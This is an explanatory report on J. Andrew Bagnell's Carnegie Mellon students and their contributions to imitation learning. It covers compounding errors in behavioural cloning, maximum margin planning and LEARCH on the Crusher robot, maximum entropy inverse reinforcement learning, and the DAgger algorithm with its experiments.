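# J. Andrew Bagnell's students and their influence on imitation learning

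## Bagnell, his students and the problem they worked on

J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell is a roboticist who works on machine learning for systems that make decisions. He is co-founder and chief scientist of the self-driving company Aurora and a consulting professor at Carnegie Mellon University. While on the full-time faculty there, he built a research group in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make decisions from an expert's demonstrations or corrections. He and his doctoral students developed one approach in which the computer infers what the expert is trying to achieve and another in which the expert corrects the computer while it is acting.

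Bagnell studied electrical engineering at the University of Florida and joined Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 2000, according to *Drew Bagnell*, a speaker profile on VideoLectures. The profile also credits him with the first helicopter control algorithm to use reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a reward. He finished his doctorate under Jeff Schneider in 2004, according to *J Andrew Bagnell*, an entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics. His official Aurora biography lists him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon from 2004 to 2018 and also at Uber's self-driving group in 2015 and 2016. Aurora dates its formation to 2017 but lists Bagnell as its chief technical officer from December 2016. He held that job until July 2020.

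On his CMU Robotics Institute page, Bagnell describes his interest as "closing the loop" on complex systems, by which he means algorithms that let a system observe its own operation and improve. The phrase fits the imitation work because the obvious way of imitating someone doesn't let the learner improve by observing its own operation.

### Copying a driver

Suppose a person drives a car around a track while a computer records, many times a second, the camera image and the angle of the steering wheel. The computer then fits a function that predicts the angle from the image. If that function controls the steering, the car should drive itself. Dean Pomerleau did this at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle called NavLab from coarse camera images. Bagnell (2015) calls this work seminal in *An Invitation to Imitation*, a tutorial on the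 field.

The fitted function is a policy, a rule that maps what the learner observes to an action. Behavioural cloning fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, from examples that include the right answer. The method is attractive because most people can drive, though nobody knows how to write down all the rules of driving, and because the statistics of fitting functions to examples are well understood.

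Bagnell's tutorial gives an example in which this approach fails even though the policy passes the tests of supervised learning. His student Stéphane Ross recorded a person playing a racing video game and fitted a linear function from a simplified screen image to the steering angle. The resulting policy drove off the road three or four times per lap. Bagnell reports that a linear function was adequate for the task. The policy had not merely memorised its training examples, since its error on new examples was close to its training error. More recordings of the same kind did not fix the problem.

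### Errors that change what the learner sees next

Supervised learning assumes that a prediction does not affect the examples that come after it. This holds for a program that reads handwritten digits, since misreading one does not change which digits come next, but it does not hold for driving. If a policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves off the centre of the road, where the expert seldom drove, and the next image looks unlike most of those in the recordings. The policy is more likely to err on an unfamiliar image, so the car drifts further and the images become even less familiar. This difference between the situations seen in training and those the learner meets when it acts is called covariate shift, and here the learner's own mistakes cause it.

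Some arithmetic shows how much damage it can do. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs on a situation drawn from the expert's own driving, and let T be the horizon, the number of decisions in the task. If errors left the future alone, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. Now take the worst case, in which one error puts the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong as well. A first error at decision t then costs T − t + 1 mistakes, and it happens with probability of at most ε. Summing over all the decisions gives

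ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the horizon. A policy that errs once in ten thousand decisions, on a lap of a thousand decisions, should make a tenth of a mistake per lap by the first count. By the second it makes nearly fifty. Ross and Bagnell published the quadratic result in 2010, and Bagnell's tutorial presents it as the best guarantee one can hope for from behavioural cloning alone.

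The guarantee covers the worst case, and mistakes do less harm in many tasks. Bagnell writes in a note that T should stand for how long a single mistake can keep doing harm, which may be much shorter than the task. A car that always returns to the centre within ten decisions makes at most ten bad decisions per error, however long the lap.

Bagnell gives two reasons for not recording the expert in every situation that could arise. The set of possible images is far too large, and even with all of them, the learner may be unable to represent any policy that handles every one correctly. The assumption that the learner can represent such a policy is called realizability, and he thinks it is generally far too strict. Researchers are still working out how much this assumption matters. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) examines when it helps to let the learner act during training, and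 *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) examines the same question for language models, with the failure of realizability and the horizon as factors.

Pomerleau had encountered the problem before Bagnell's group, while working on a self-driving car. Bagnell credits him with seeing it clearly and with fighting it by using synthetic images, continuing training as the car drove, and giving hard examples extra weight. Ross and Bagnell added a measure of how fast the errors can pile up, and then a general procedure, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert labels the situations that the learner itself gets into.

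### Actions without their purpose

Another weakness of copying, unrelated to drift, is that it leaves out the goal behind the expert's actions. The policy only maps the current image to the current action.

This hardly matters on a track, where the whole task is to follow the road, but it mattered a great deal for Crusher, a large off-road robot that Carnegie Mellon roboticists developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Crusher drove thousands of kilometres over rough country, following waypoints that people typically set half a kilometre to ten kilometres apart. Between waypoints, it had to choose whether to go round a wood or through it. Bagnell doubts that a purely reactive policy could make meaningful progress on such a task, because the right turn at a given bush depends on what lies behind it and where the robot is going. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich start from the same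 complaint in *Maximum Margin Planning*, that standard supervised techniques often have difficulty with sequential, goal-directed behaviour.

Roboticists already had a good way to pursue distant goals, which was to plan. A robot like Crusher turns its sensor readings into features of each patch of ground, such as slope, texture or the presence of rock. It then boils these down to one number per patch, the cost of crossing it. A planning program finds the cheapest route to the goal, the robot drives a little of it, the sensors report new ground, and the program plans again. The rule that turns features into numbers is the cost function: it scores how undesirable states, actions or paths are. (A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

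In this arrangement the planner handles foresight, and the cost function encodes everything the robot prefers or avoids. Engineers wrote the cost function by hand. Bagnell cites the thesis of David Silver, who worked on Crusher's costs, for the finding that it needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other piece of code. A new sensor meant new features, which needed new costs, and a change to the planner could disrupt the costs too.

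The group's answer was to keep the existing planner and learn its costs from an expert. A person drives the robot across representative terrain, and the computer looks for a cost function that gives the person's route the lowest, or nearly the lowest, total cost. This is inverse optimal control, which many researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Search*, the doctoral thesis that came out of this work, Ratliff (2009) describes designing learning methods to suit the planners that robots already had, rather than following the fashion for replacing all of a robot's software with one trained network.

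The reason to learn costs instead of actions is that costs apply better in new places. A planner that knows "bushes are worse than grass" can work out its own turns on a different hillside, where "turn left here" would be useless. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this point in 2000, before any of Bagnell's students took up the subject, and the control theorist Rudolf Kalman had posed the inverse problem for simple linear systems in 1964.

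Learning a cost function requires solving a planning problem repeatedly during training, which is practical only if the planner is fast. Bagnell advises learning costs where possible and falling back on learning actions directly where planning takes too much computation. In a 2009 paper, Ratliff, Ziebart and their co-authors combined the two approaches in a method they called inverse optimal heuristic control. Ziebart's homepage from his time at Carnegie Mellon summarises the method, in which a planner works on a coarse description of the problem and a behavioural-cloning component handles the detail. The researchers tested it on the turns taxi drivers made and on people walking around an office.

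### Students and collaborators

Eight people who earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon between 2009 and 2026 did most of the work this report covers, and Bagnell supervised or helped supervise nearly all of them.

| Person | Thesis | Supervisors | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Ratliff | 2009 | Bagnell | Maximum margin planning: learning a planner's costs so that its plans match the expert's |
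| David Silver | 2010 | Tony Stentz (Bagnell on the committee) | Learning costs from imperfect demonstrations on full-size off-road robots |
| Brian Ziebart (now professor, University of Illinois Chicago) | 2010 | Bagnell, Anind Dey | Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its extension, maximum causal entropy |
| Stéphane Ross | 2013 | Bagnell | Analysis of compounding errors; DAgger |
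| Arun Venkatraman | 2017 | Bagnell, Martial Hebert | Correction of a forecasting model's own accumulated errors |
| Wen Sun (now assistant professor, Cornell) | 2019 | Bagnell (likely) | Interactive imitation with neural networks; imitation from observation without recorded actions |
| Anirudh Vemula | 2022 | Bagnell | Comparison of exploring by varying a policy's parameters and by varying its actions |
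| Gokul Swamy (seeking a post in spring 2026) | 2026 | Bagnell, Zhiwei Steven Wu | Game-theoretic account of when imitation avoids compounding errors; faster inverse reinforcement learning |

Silver is the exception, because the notice of his thesis defence, *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, lists Tony Stentz as chair and Bagnell as an ordinary committee member. The table includes him because of his research topic and collaborators. He is not the David Silver of Google DeepMind, who received his doctorate from the University of Alberta in 2009. The dblp bibliography lists the two men separately, but casual accounts of the field can easily confuse them.

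The evidence for who supervised the other students is uneven. The CMU Robotics Institute's *PhD Thesis Defense* notice for Ratliff lists Bagnell as chair, a role normally held by the supervisor. Ziebart names both of his advisers himself. *Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) lists Bagnell and Hebert as co-chairs, and *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) lists Bagnell and Wu. For Ross and Vemula, the evidence comes from Neurotree, and in Ross's case it agrees with a series of papers written with Bagnell. Sun's CV from early 2025 names no supervisor but lists thirteen papers written with Bagnell between 2015 and 2019, so it is a safe guess that Bagnell supervised Sun.

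UIC's page on Brian Ziebart lists him as a full professor. Runzhe Wu, a doctoral student at Cornell, names Sun as his adviser. Swamy defended his thesis in April 2026 and wrote on his homepage soon afterwards that he was on the job market.

Compounding errors also affect forecasting, which was Venkatraman's subject. A model that forecasts a video or a machine's motion ten steps ahead uses each forecast as the input for the next, so it soon has to work from inputs that contain its own mistakes, as the drifting driver does. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, treated the recorded data as the expert. Wherever the model's forecast had strayed from the data, the recording supplied the value it should have produced next.

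Several people who often appear beside these names were collaborators, not Bagnell's doctoral students. Geoffrey Gordon, also at Carnegie Mellon, wrote the DAgger paper with Ross and Bagnell and sat on the thesis committees of Ratliff and Swamy, seventeen years apart. Anind Dey co-supervised Ziebart. Martin Zinkevich was at the University of Alberta when he worked on maximum margin planning. Kris Kitani, whom Neurotree lists as a postdoctoral researcher with Bagnell, used inverse optimal control to predict where pedestrians would walk. Byron Boots, then at Georgia Tech, examined Venkatraman's thesis and wrote several papers with Sun and Bagnell. Sanjiban Choudhury co-wrote much of Swamy's early work.

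### What counts as influence

Ideas about learning from corrections and from inferred rewards are now common across machine learning, but some of their connections to this group are far better documented than others.

The firmest evidence of influence comes from cases where members of the group applied an idea themselves. In *Learning to search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) report hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving through complex natural terrain using cost functions learned from demonstration, so the origin of the robot's method is clear. Former students' later work also counts if it uses the same ideas, because they brought those ideas with them.

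The best evidence that the group influenced outside researchers is their own statement that they took an idea from it. Bagnell's tutorial mentions researchers elsewhere who had applied DAgger to Atari games by 2014, and their use of the algorithm under that name leaves little doubt about where it came from. A citation alone is weaker evidence. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, a 2026 paper on language-model training, cites Ross and Bagnell, the DAgger paper and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. These citations clearly show familiarity with the group's work, but not which of the paper's ideas began there.

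Some methods share only the group's mathematics, which is not enough to show that the group influenced them. In Ziebart's model, the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Bagnell notes that such models generalise conditional random fields, a standard statistical tool for labelling sequences. He adds that some can also be read as optimal control disturbed by shocks the learner cannot see, citing 1994 work by the economist John Rust. Someone who uses the same exponential form today may have learned it from Ziebart, a statistics course or an economist.

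## Inferring the cost function behind expert behaviour

Inverse optimal control is ambiguous because many cost functions can explain the same route. If every patch of ground has zero cost, for example, every route is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, a set that always includes the useless one that is zero everywhere.

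Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without settling which reward was the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or colliding with another car. Let μ be the average total of each feature that a policy collects, with later moments counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then w·μ, where w is the list of weights. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

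|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

for any weights of length at most one. The learner therefore does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, whatever that standard is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding the reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the widest margin has shrunk to ε. In a simulated highway test, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, giving collisions a positive weight for the nasty driver and a negative one for the polite driver, although Abbeel and Ng warn that the weights are not guaranteed to be the true ones.

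The algorithm's output doesn't suit a robot that already has a planner. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) point out in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* that the algorithm ends with a random mixture of several policies and has no mechanism for matching the expert's behaviour directly.

### Maximum margin planning

Nathan Ratliff's method, maximum margin planning, produces a single cost function for an existing planner. It starts with a set of maps of the same ground, each recording one feature, such as elevation, slope or vegetation. The cost of a map cell is a weighted sum of its features, and the cost of a path is the sum of its cells' costs. If w is the vector of weights and F(P) is the vector of feature totals along path P, the path's cost is w·F(P).

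Ratliff and colleagues require the expert's path to beat every other path by a margin that grows with the difference between them. The simplest measure of difference, L(P), counts the cells on P that the expert did not visit. The requirement is

w·F(expert) ≤ w·F(P) − L(P), for every path P.

A path that strays from the expert's by one cell need only cost slightly more, while a completely different path must cost much more. Setting all the weights to zero no longer works, because it leaves no margin. The method also penalizes large weights, since otherwise scaling up every weight could produce any margin. Where no weights can satisfy every requirement, the method allows some violation but penalizes it.

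There are far too many paths to check one by one, but checking the most threatening one is enough. That is the path with the lowest value of w·F(P) − L(P), and the planner can find it if the program first makes every cell off the expert's route cheaper by one. Call this path P*. If the expert's path passes the test against P*, it passes against all the others. If it fails, the program changes the weights:

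w ← w − α(F(expert) − F(P*) + λw).

Here α sets the step size and λ controls how strongly the update favours small weights. This is a subgradient update, a version of gradient descent for functions with sharp corners.

Suppose grass and bushes both start with a weight of 1. The expert goes around the bushes through ten cells of grass, at a cost of 10, and the planner cuts through four cells of grass and three of bushes, at a cost of 7. With α at 0.1 and λ ignored, the weight of grass falls by 0.6 and the weight of bushes rises by 0.3. The expert's path now costs 4 and the shortcut costs 5.5, a difference of 1.5. If five of the shortcut's cells lie off the expert's path, the required margin is 5, so training continues.

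This is structured prediction, the prediction of an output whose parts depend on one another. For example, a program reads a handwritten word better if it chooses the letters together, and the steps of a path make sense only as parts of a whole route. Other researchers had already developed maximum margin methods for such problems. Ratliff and colleagues treated the path as the output and used the robot's own planner to search for the best one, which made the method practical on maps too large for a general-purpose optimiser to represent.

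They also analysed a version that learns from maps one at a time. If some set of weights meets every margin, the total mismatch over n maps grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, so the average mismatch per map tends to zero. Similar guarantees later became central to DAgger.

In the experiments, one example path along a road in a satellite image was enough for the planner to follow roads in a different part of the image. When the example path stayed under the trees instead, the planner did too.

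The researchers compared the method with behavioural cloning on a second set of data, from a helicopter's laser scans. The cloned policy typically predicted the expert's next step correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete paths matched the expert's poorly. The researchers also had a person label regions as low, medium or high cost. This map looked right but led to clearly worse routes, even though the labeller had already seen the costs that maximum margin planning had learned. A cost map is hard to judge by eye because what matters is the route a planner makes from it.

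### Features chosen by hand

A weighted sum can express only what its features allow. If a robot should avoid dark ground only where it is also rough, separate weights for darkness and roughness won't capture the rule, so an engineer has to invent a feature that combines them. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a project page by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, lists feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning.

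*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) lets the program create new features during training. The later version, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), learns a nonlinear cost function directly. In each round, the planner finds its best path under the current costs. Cells that only the planner crossed become examples of where the cost should rise, and cells that only the expert crossed become examples of where it should fall. An ordinary regression program, such as a small neural network or decision tree, fits a function R to these examples, and LEARCH multiplies the old cost by exp(ηR), where η is the step size. This keeps costs positive, as most planners require, and lets them range from very small to very large.

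This reduces the manual work, but someone still has to choose the input measurements. A flexible function can also overfit a small set of demonstrations.

### Field tests on Crusher

David Silver applied LEARCH to Crusher, the off-road robot whose costs had taken so much effort to write by hand. Crusher got information about the ground from satellite and aerial data collected before a run and from its own cameras and laser sensors, and each source needed its own cost function.

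Silver and colleagues timed two ways of making a cost map from overhead data for a two-square-kilometre site. Labelling terrain types and tuning a cost for each took an hour of expert work, while drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes. The learned map also reproduced other expert-drawn paths more closely, with a mismatch of 0.43 compared with 0.56 for the hand-tuned map, where zero is a perfect match.

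They then drove Crusher over the same course twice at each of two sites, changing only the overhead map. They scored each run by the total cost of the ground it crossed, as judged by Crusher's onboard sensors using a cost function that engineers had tuned by hand. The learned map lowered the total by 23 per cent on one course, from 14,385 to 11,108, and by 15 per cent on the other, from 21,220 to 17,942. The routes were slightly longer but crossed easier ground. Two courses are a small sample, but the scoring did not depend on the map being tested. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) reported over 300 kilometres of autonomous driving with learned maps, and by 2010 the total monitored by the project's sponsor had passed 600.

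The onboard cost function was a harder test, because the hand-tuned version was already very good. Engineers had worked on it for more than three years, making 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. The learned versions used about three kilometres of driving by remote control, which took a few hours of human time. The team compared four cost functions, each on 295 drives between waypoints, covering more than 150 kilometres in all.

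| Onboard cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Safety stops per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the short-range planner, after adjusting the demonstrations | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

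The second row shows the effect of training with a different planner from the one that drives. Crusher's long-range planner did not account for the limits on how the vehicle could turn, so moderate costs were enough to steer it round an obstacle. Those costs were too low for the short-range planner, which chose the actual manoeuvres, and people had to stop the robot twice as often. For the last row, the researchers first replaced each stretch of the expert's path with the closest manoeuvre the short-range planner could make. That version drove faster than the hand-tuned one and backed up less. The difference in safety stops was not statistically significant, but with only about eight or nine stops per system, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence for equal safety is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the saving in labour.

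Real demonstrations also contain mistakes. If a driver heads into a dead end and then turns round, the recorded route is hard to explain as the lowest-cost way to get anywhere. In one experiment, Silver and colleagues removed the roughly 10 per cent of moments that fitted worst with the rest of a demonstration, which slightly improved performance on new examples.

### Giving every path a probability

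Brian Ziebart's method makes inconsistency part of the model. Two taxi drivers with the same destination may take different roads, and one driver may vary from day to day. Maximum margin planning treats such variation as a violation of its requirements. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every path a probability:

P(path) = exp(−cost of path) / Z,

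where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

If two routes to the same place have costs 1 and 2, their probabilities are proportional to exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so the driver takes them with probabilities 0.368/0.503 = 0.73 and 0.135/0.503 = 0.27. Adding 10 to both costs doesn't change these probabilities, because only the difference matters. If the costs are 10 and 20, the driver almost never takes the higher-cost route. The scale of the costs therefore represents how consistent the driver is. Setting all costs to zero predicts an even split, which doesn't fit a driver who clearly prefers one route.

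The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the expert's average feature totals, and the principle is to choose the most uncertain of them, so that the model adds no preferences that the data don't support. When outcomes are predictable, the exponential formula gives this distribution. Because the learner still matches the expert's feature totals, it keeps Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee.

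Learning means adjusting the weights until the recorded paths are as probable as possible. The update is

w ← w + α(F(learner) − F(expert)),

where each F is now an average over paths. Suppose the dearer route in the example crosses a bridge and the expert takes it on only one trip in ten. The learner expects 0.27 bridge crossings per trip and the expert makes 0.1, so the cost of bridges rises. It goes on rising until the two routes differ by about 2.2, where the learner's probability of crossing the bridge is also 0.1. Maximum margin planning makes a similar comparison but sets the expert against a single path, whereas here the learner's total averages over every path according to its probability.

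Ziebart's main test used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. Each road segment was a state and each turn an action, with features such as the speed limit and the number of lanes. Because the model learned how much drivers valued these features rather than which streets they liked, it could also predict routes through areas where a driver had never been.

A distribution over routes also makes it possible to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a journey, which a single best path does not directly allow. If the airport and the stadium are equally likely destinations, and 73 per cent of drivers going to the airport would take a certain road but only 10 per cent of those going to the stadium would, then the probability that a driver who takes that road is going to the airport is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.10), or 88 per cent.

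In 2024, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the 2008 paper its Classic Paper Award, which goes to the paper judged most influential from a given year's conference. The citation credits Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey with "introducing entropy regularization to Reinforcement Learning", which means rewarding a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for doing the task. According to the citation, this led to more accurate prediction in forecasting, imitation learning, decision making and "Human-AI alignment".

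### When outcomes are random

On a road map, choosing a turn determines which road comes next. The 2008 formula can go badly wrong in settings where the same action can have different results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. A safe route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a place worth −100, for an average of −49.5.

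The simplest extension of the formula multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of its random outcomes. A path on which the shortcut succeeds loses only half its weight, as though the traveller could guarantee good luck by giving up log 2, or about 0.69, units of reward. If later rewards count for sufficiently less than early ones, the model predicts that a sensible traveller would take the shortcut. A learner using this model could infer the wrong preferences from a cautious expert's behaviour, or take absurd risks when trying to copy it.

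Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this in 2010. They measured only the uncertainty in the decision maker's own choices, given what the decision maker knew at the time. Randomness in the world no longer counts as variety that the model should encourage. In the resulting calculation, the value of an action averages over everything that might follow, good and bad, and the exponential formula applies only to the choice among actions:

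P(action in a state) = exp(Q − V).

Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing in the same way, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all available actions. The shortcut's Q now includes its bad outcome at full weight. When each action has only one possible outcome, the 2008 and 2010 methods give the same answer.

### From road maps to people and robot arms

The same mathematics can forecast people's behaviour as well as teach machines to imitate it. In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) applied it to weeks of recorded indoor movement to model where pedestrians would go. A robot can use such forecasts to plan a path that stays out of people's way. In 2012, Kris Kitani, working with Ziebart, Bagnell and Hebert, extended the idea to video and called it activity forecasting. Their model learned to predict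 a person's likely path from surroundings such as pavements and parked cars.

Inferring costs is harder for a robot arm than for a road network, which has a definite list of turns. An arm with several joints can move in endless ways, so the repeated planning becomes too slow. The University of Washington's *Inverse Optimal Control* (2020), a set of course slides that includes many by Bagnell, shows one solution. The robot approximates its possible movements with a graph and fits the human demonstration to it. Maximum entropy learning then finds the costs on the graph, and a separate program smooths the chosen path into a movement the arm can make. The robot in the slides learned to carry a cup upright without passing it over a laptop. It used about 95 features, such as distances to objects and whether an object was electronic, so people still did much of the work of deciding what might matter.

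Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, uses sampling to reduce the computation needed for planning. The maximum entropy update needs the average features of the learner's paths, and computing that average exactly means solving the whole planning problem. Guided cost learning instead draws paths from an approximate policy and corrects for the approximation by giving each path a weight of exp(−cost)/q, where q is the policy's probability of producing that path. After each change to the costs, it improves the policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning rather than solving the problem from scratch. Gleave and Toyer note that it needed several special tricks to work well. The method descends directly from Ziebart's, since it estimates the same gradient.

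Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon developed generative adversarial imitation learning from maximum causal entropy in the same year. One neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner is trained to fool it. This avoids solving a full planning problem for every new cost function, but it loses much of what attracted Ratliff and Silver to cost functions. Once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the best discriminator does no better than chance, so it contains no preferences that a planner could use on new terrain.

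Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, builds a reward function into the discriminator so that it can be recovered after training. Gleave and Toyer report that the method has worked on simulated robots and some Atari games, though its main theoretical results assume that the outcomes of actions are not random.

### The ambiguity that remains

Maximum entropy is a principled way to choose among explanations, but it cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If a reward function adds a bonus for entering a town and subtracts the same amount for leaving, the two cancel on any trip through the town, provided later rewards are not discounted. The change therefore gives drivers heading for the same destination no reason to change their route. More generally, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s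 to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, where φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which rewards are discounted at each step.

Other differences change the best policy, but only in situations that the expert never reached. Gleave and Toyer suggest asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, which can settle such cases but takes more thought than doing the task. Without extra information of this kind, a robot that has watched an expert drive only through forest has no evidence about the cost of crossing a frozen lake. Its planner will still assign the lake a cost, based on whatever features the ice shares with the ground the expert drove on.

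## Correcting the learner in the situations it reaches

The group's remedy for covariate shift is to have the expert supply the right action wherever the learner ends up, which relies on the expert knowing what to do in situations they never demonstrated. For example, a driver who has demonstrated only forest routes still knows what to do at the edge of a frozen lake, and could tell the robot if it arrived at one.

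### What an error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, stated the quadratic growth of errors as a general bound on cost. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of following policy π for T decisions, where each decision costs between 0 and 1. If π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

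When T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra-cost term is 100, the highest total cost such a task can have. A policy that copies the expert correctly 99 times in 100 therefore has no useful guarantee.

In real tasks, one mistake can lead to many more even when the total falls well short of the worst case. Suppose every item in a yes-or-no sequence should repeat the one before it, and a program copies wrongly one time in a hundred. After an error, it keeps copying the wrong answer until another error reverses it. A formula that Matti Kääriäinen derived in 2006 gives an average of about 29 mistakes over 100 items. The program would average one mistake if someone gave it the correct previous item each time.

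### Earlier methods that trained on the learner's path

Daumé, Langford and Marcu trained a learner on situations it produced itself before Bagnell's group did. Their paper *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) presents SEARN, a method for problems such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. SEARN chooses the labels one at a time, starting with a policy that reads the right answers off the training data. In each round it runs the current policy, and at every decision it tries each possible label and lets the policy finish the sentence. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the resulting losses, which measure how much each choice matters.

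SEARN then mixes the new classifier into the old policy, choosing at random which of them acts at each decision. The theory holds only if the mixing is slow. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) gives a limit of 2T³ ln T rounds for SEARN's guarantee, which is over nine million when T is 100. In practice, people run far fewer.

Ross and Bagnell offered two remedies in 2010. Forward training fits a separate policy for each time step, in order, so that each policy trains on the situations the earlier ones create. A task with a thousand decisions therefore needs a thousand policies. Like SEARN, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert in control and gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies. Some policies in the mixture are worse than others, so a car can still leave the road if it draws a bad one at the wrong moment.

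### DAgger step by step

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, an algorithm that replaced the mixture with a single policy and a growing dataset.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the combined policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each decision the expert has control with probability βᵢ, and the learner has control otherwise.
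3. Run πᵢ on the task for one or more trajectories of T decisions.
4. Record every situation along the way with the action the expert would take there, whoever was in control.
5. Add these pairs to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The mixing parameter β usually starts at 1, so the first round is plain behavioural cloning. In the simplest version, β drops to 0 after that round and the learner acts alone. A more gradual schedule halves β every round. The expert and learner share control because early policies lead to situations a better policy would never reach, and labelling those wastes the expert's time. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero.

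Step 5 matters because the learner reaches different situations when its policy changes. If it trained only on data from the latest round, it could correct one mistake but start repeating an earlier one.

### Why one of the policies must be good

The proof treats training as a game played in rounds. In each round the learner chooses a policy, then incurs a loss that measures how poorly the policy matches the expert in the situations that come up. A learner is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss function is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

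Leave the expert out of the driving for simplicity. Each policy's loss is then its loss in the situations it creates for itself, which is what counts once the expert has gone home. The best of N numbers cannot exceed their average, so

loss of the best policy ≤ average loss over N rounds ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

Here ε_N is the loss of the best fixed policy on all the data, and γ_N is the average regret, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

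Turning that loss into a cost takes another step. Imagine that the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Moving the handover one decision later adds the price of a single action by the learner, followed by the expert's recovery. That price is zero where the two agree. Where they disagree, let u be the most it can be. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end adds up T such prices, which gives

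J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with T. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

For T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the main extra-cost term is 1 for DAgger, compared with 100 for cloning. This slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε measures something different for each method. Cloning needs a low error only in the expert's situations, while DAgger needs some policy that does well in all the situations its successive learners have reached, which are harder to fit.

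The value of u is at most 1 if the cost only counts departures from the expert's choices, and it stays small if the expert can recover from an error within a few steps. But if a single error can add cost for the rest of the task, as falling off a cliff would, u is of order T and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, the racing game in which Ross's linear policy kept leaving the road. The policy steered using a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap of data, or about a thousand examples. Extra recorded laps had not helped behavioural cloning because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. The policy trained with SMILe still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while the one trained with DAgger had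 almost stopped falling after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which let it simulate the exact result of each button press. The learner had only features of the screen image. The score was the average distance Mario covered on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The best version of DAgger, which halved β each round, reached 3,030, while the version that handed control to the learner after the first round reached 2,980. Both beat SMILe and every SEARN setting the researchers tried.

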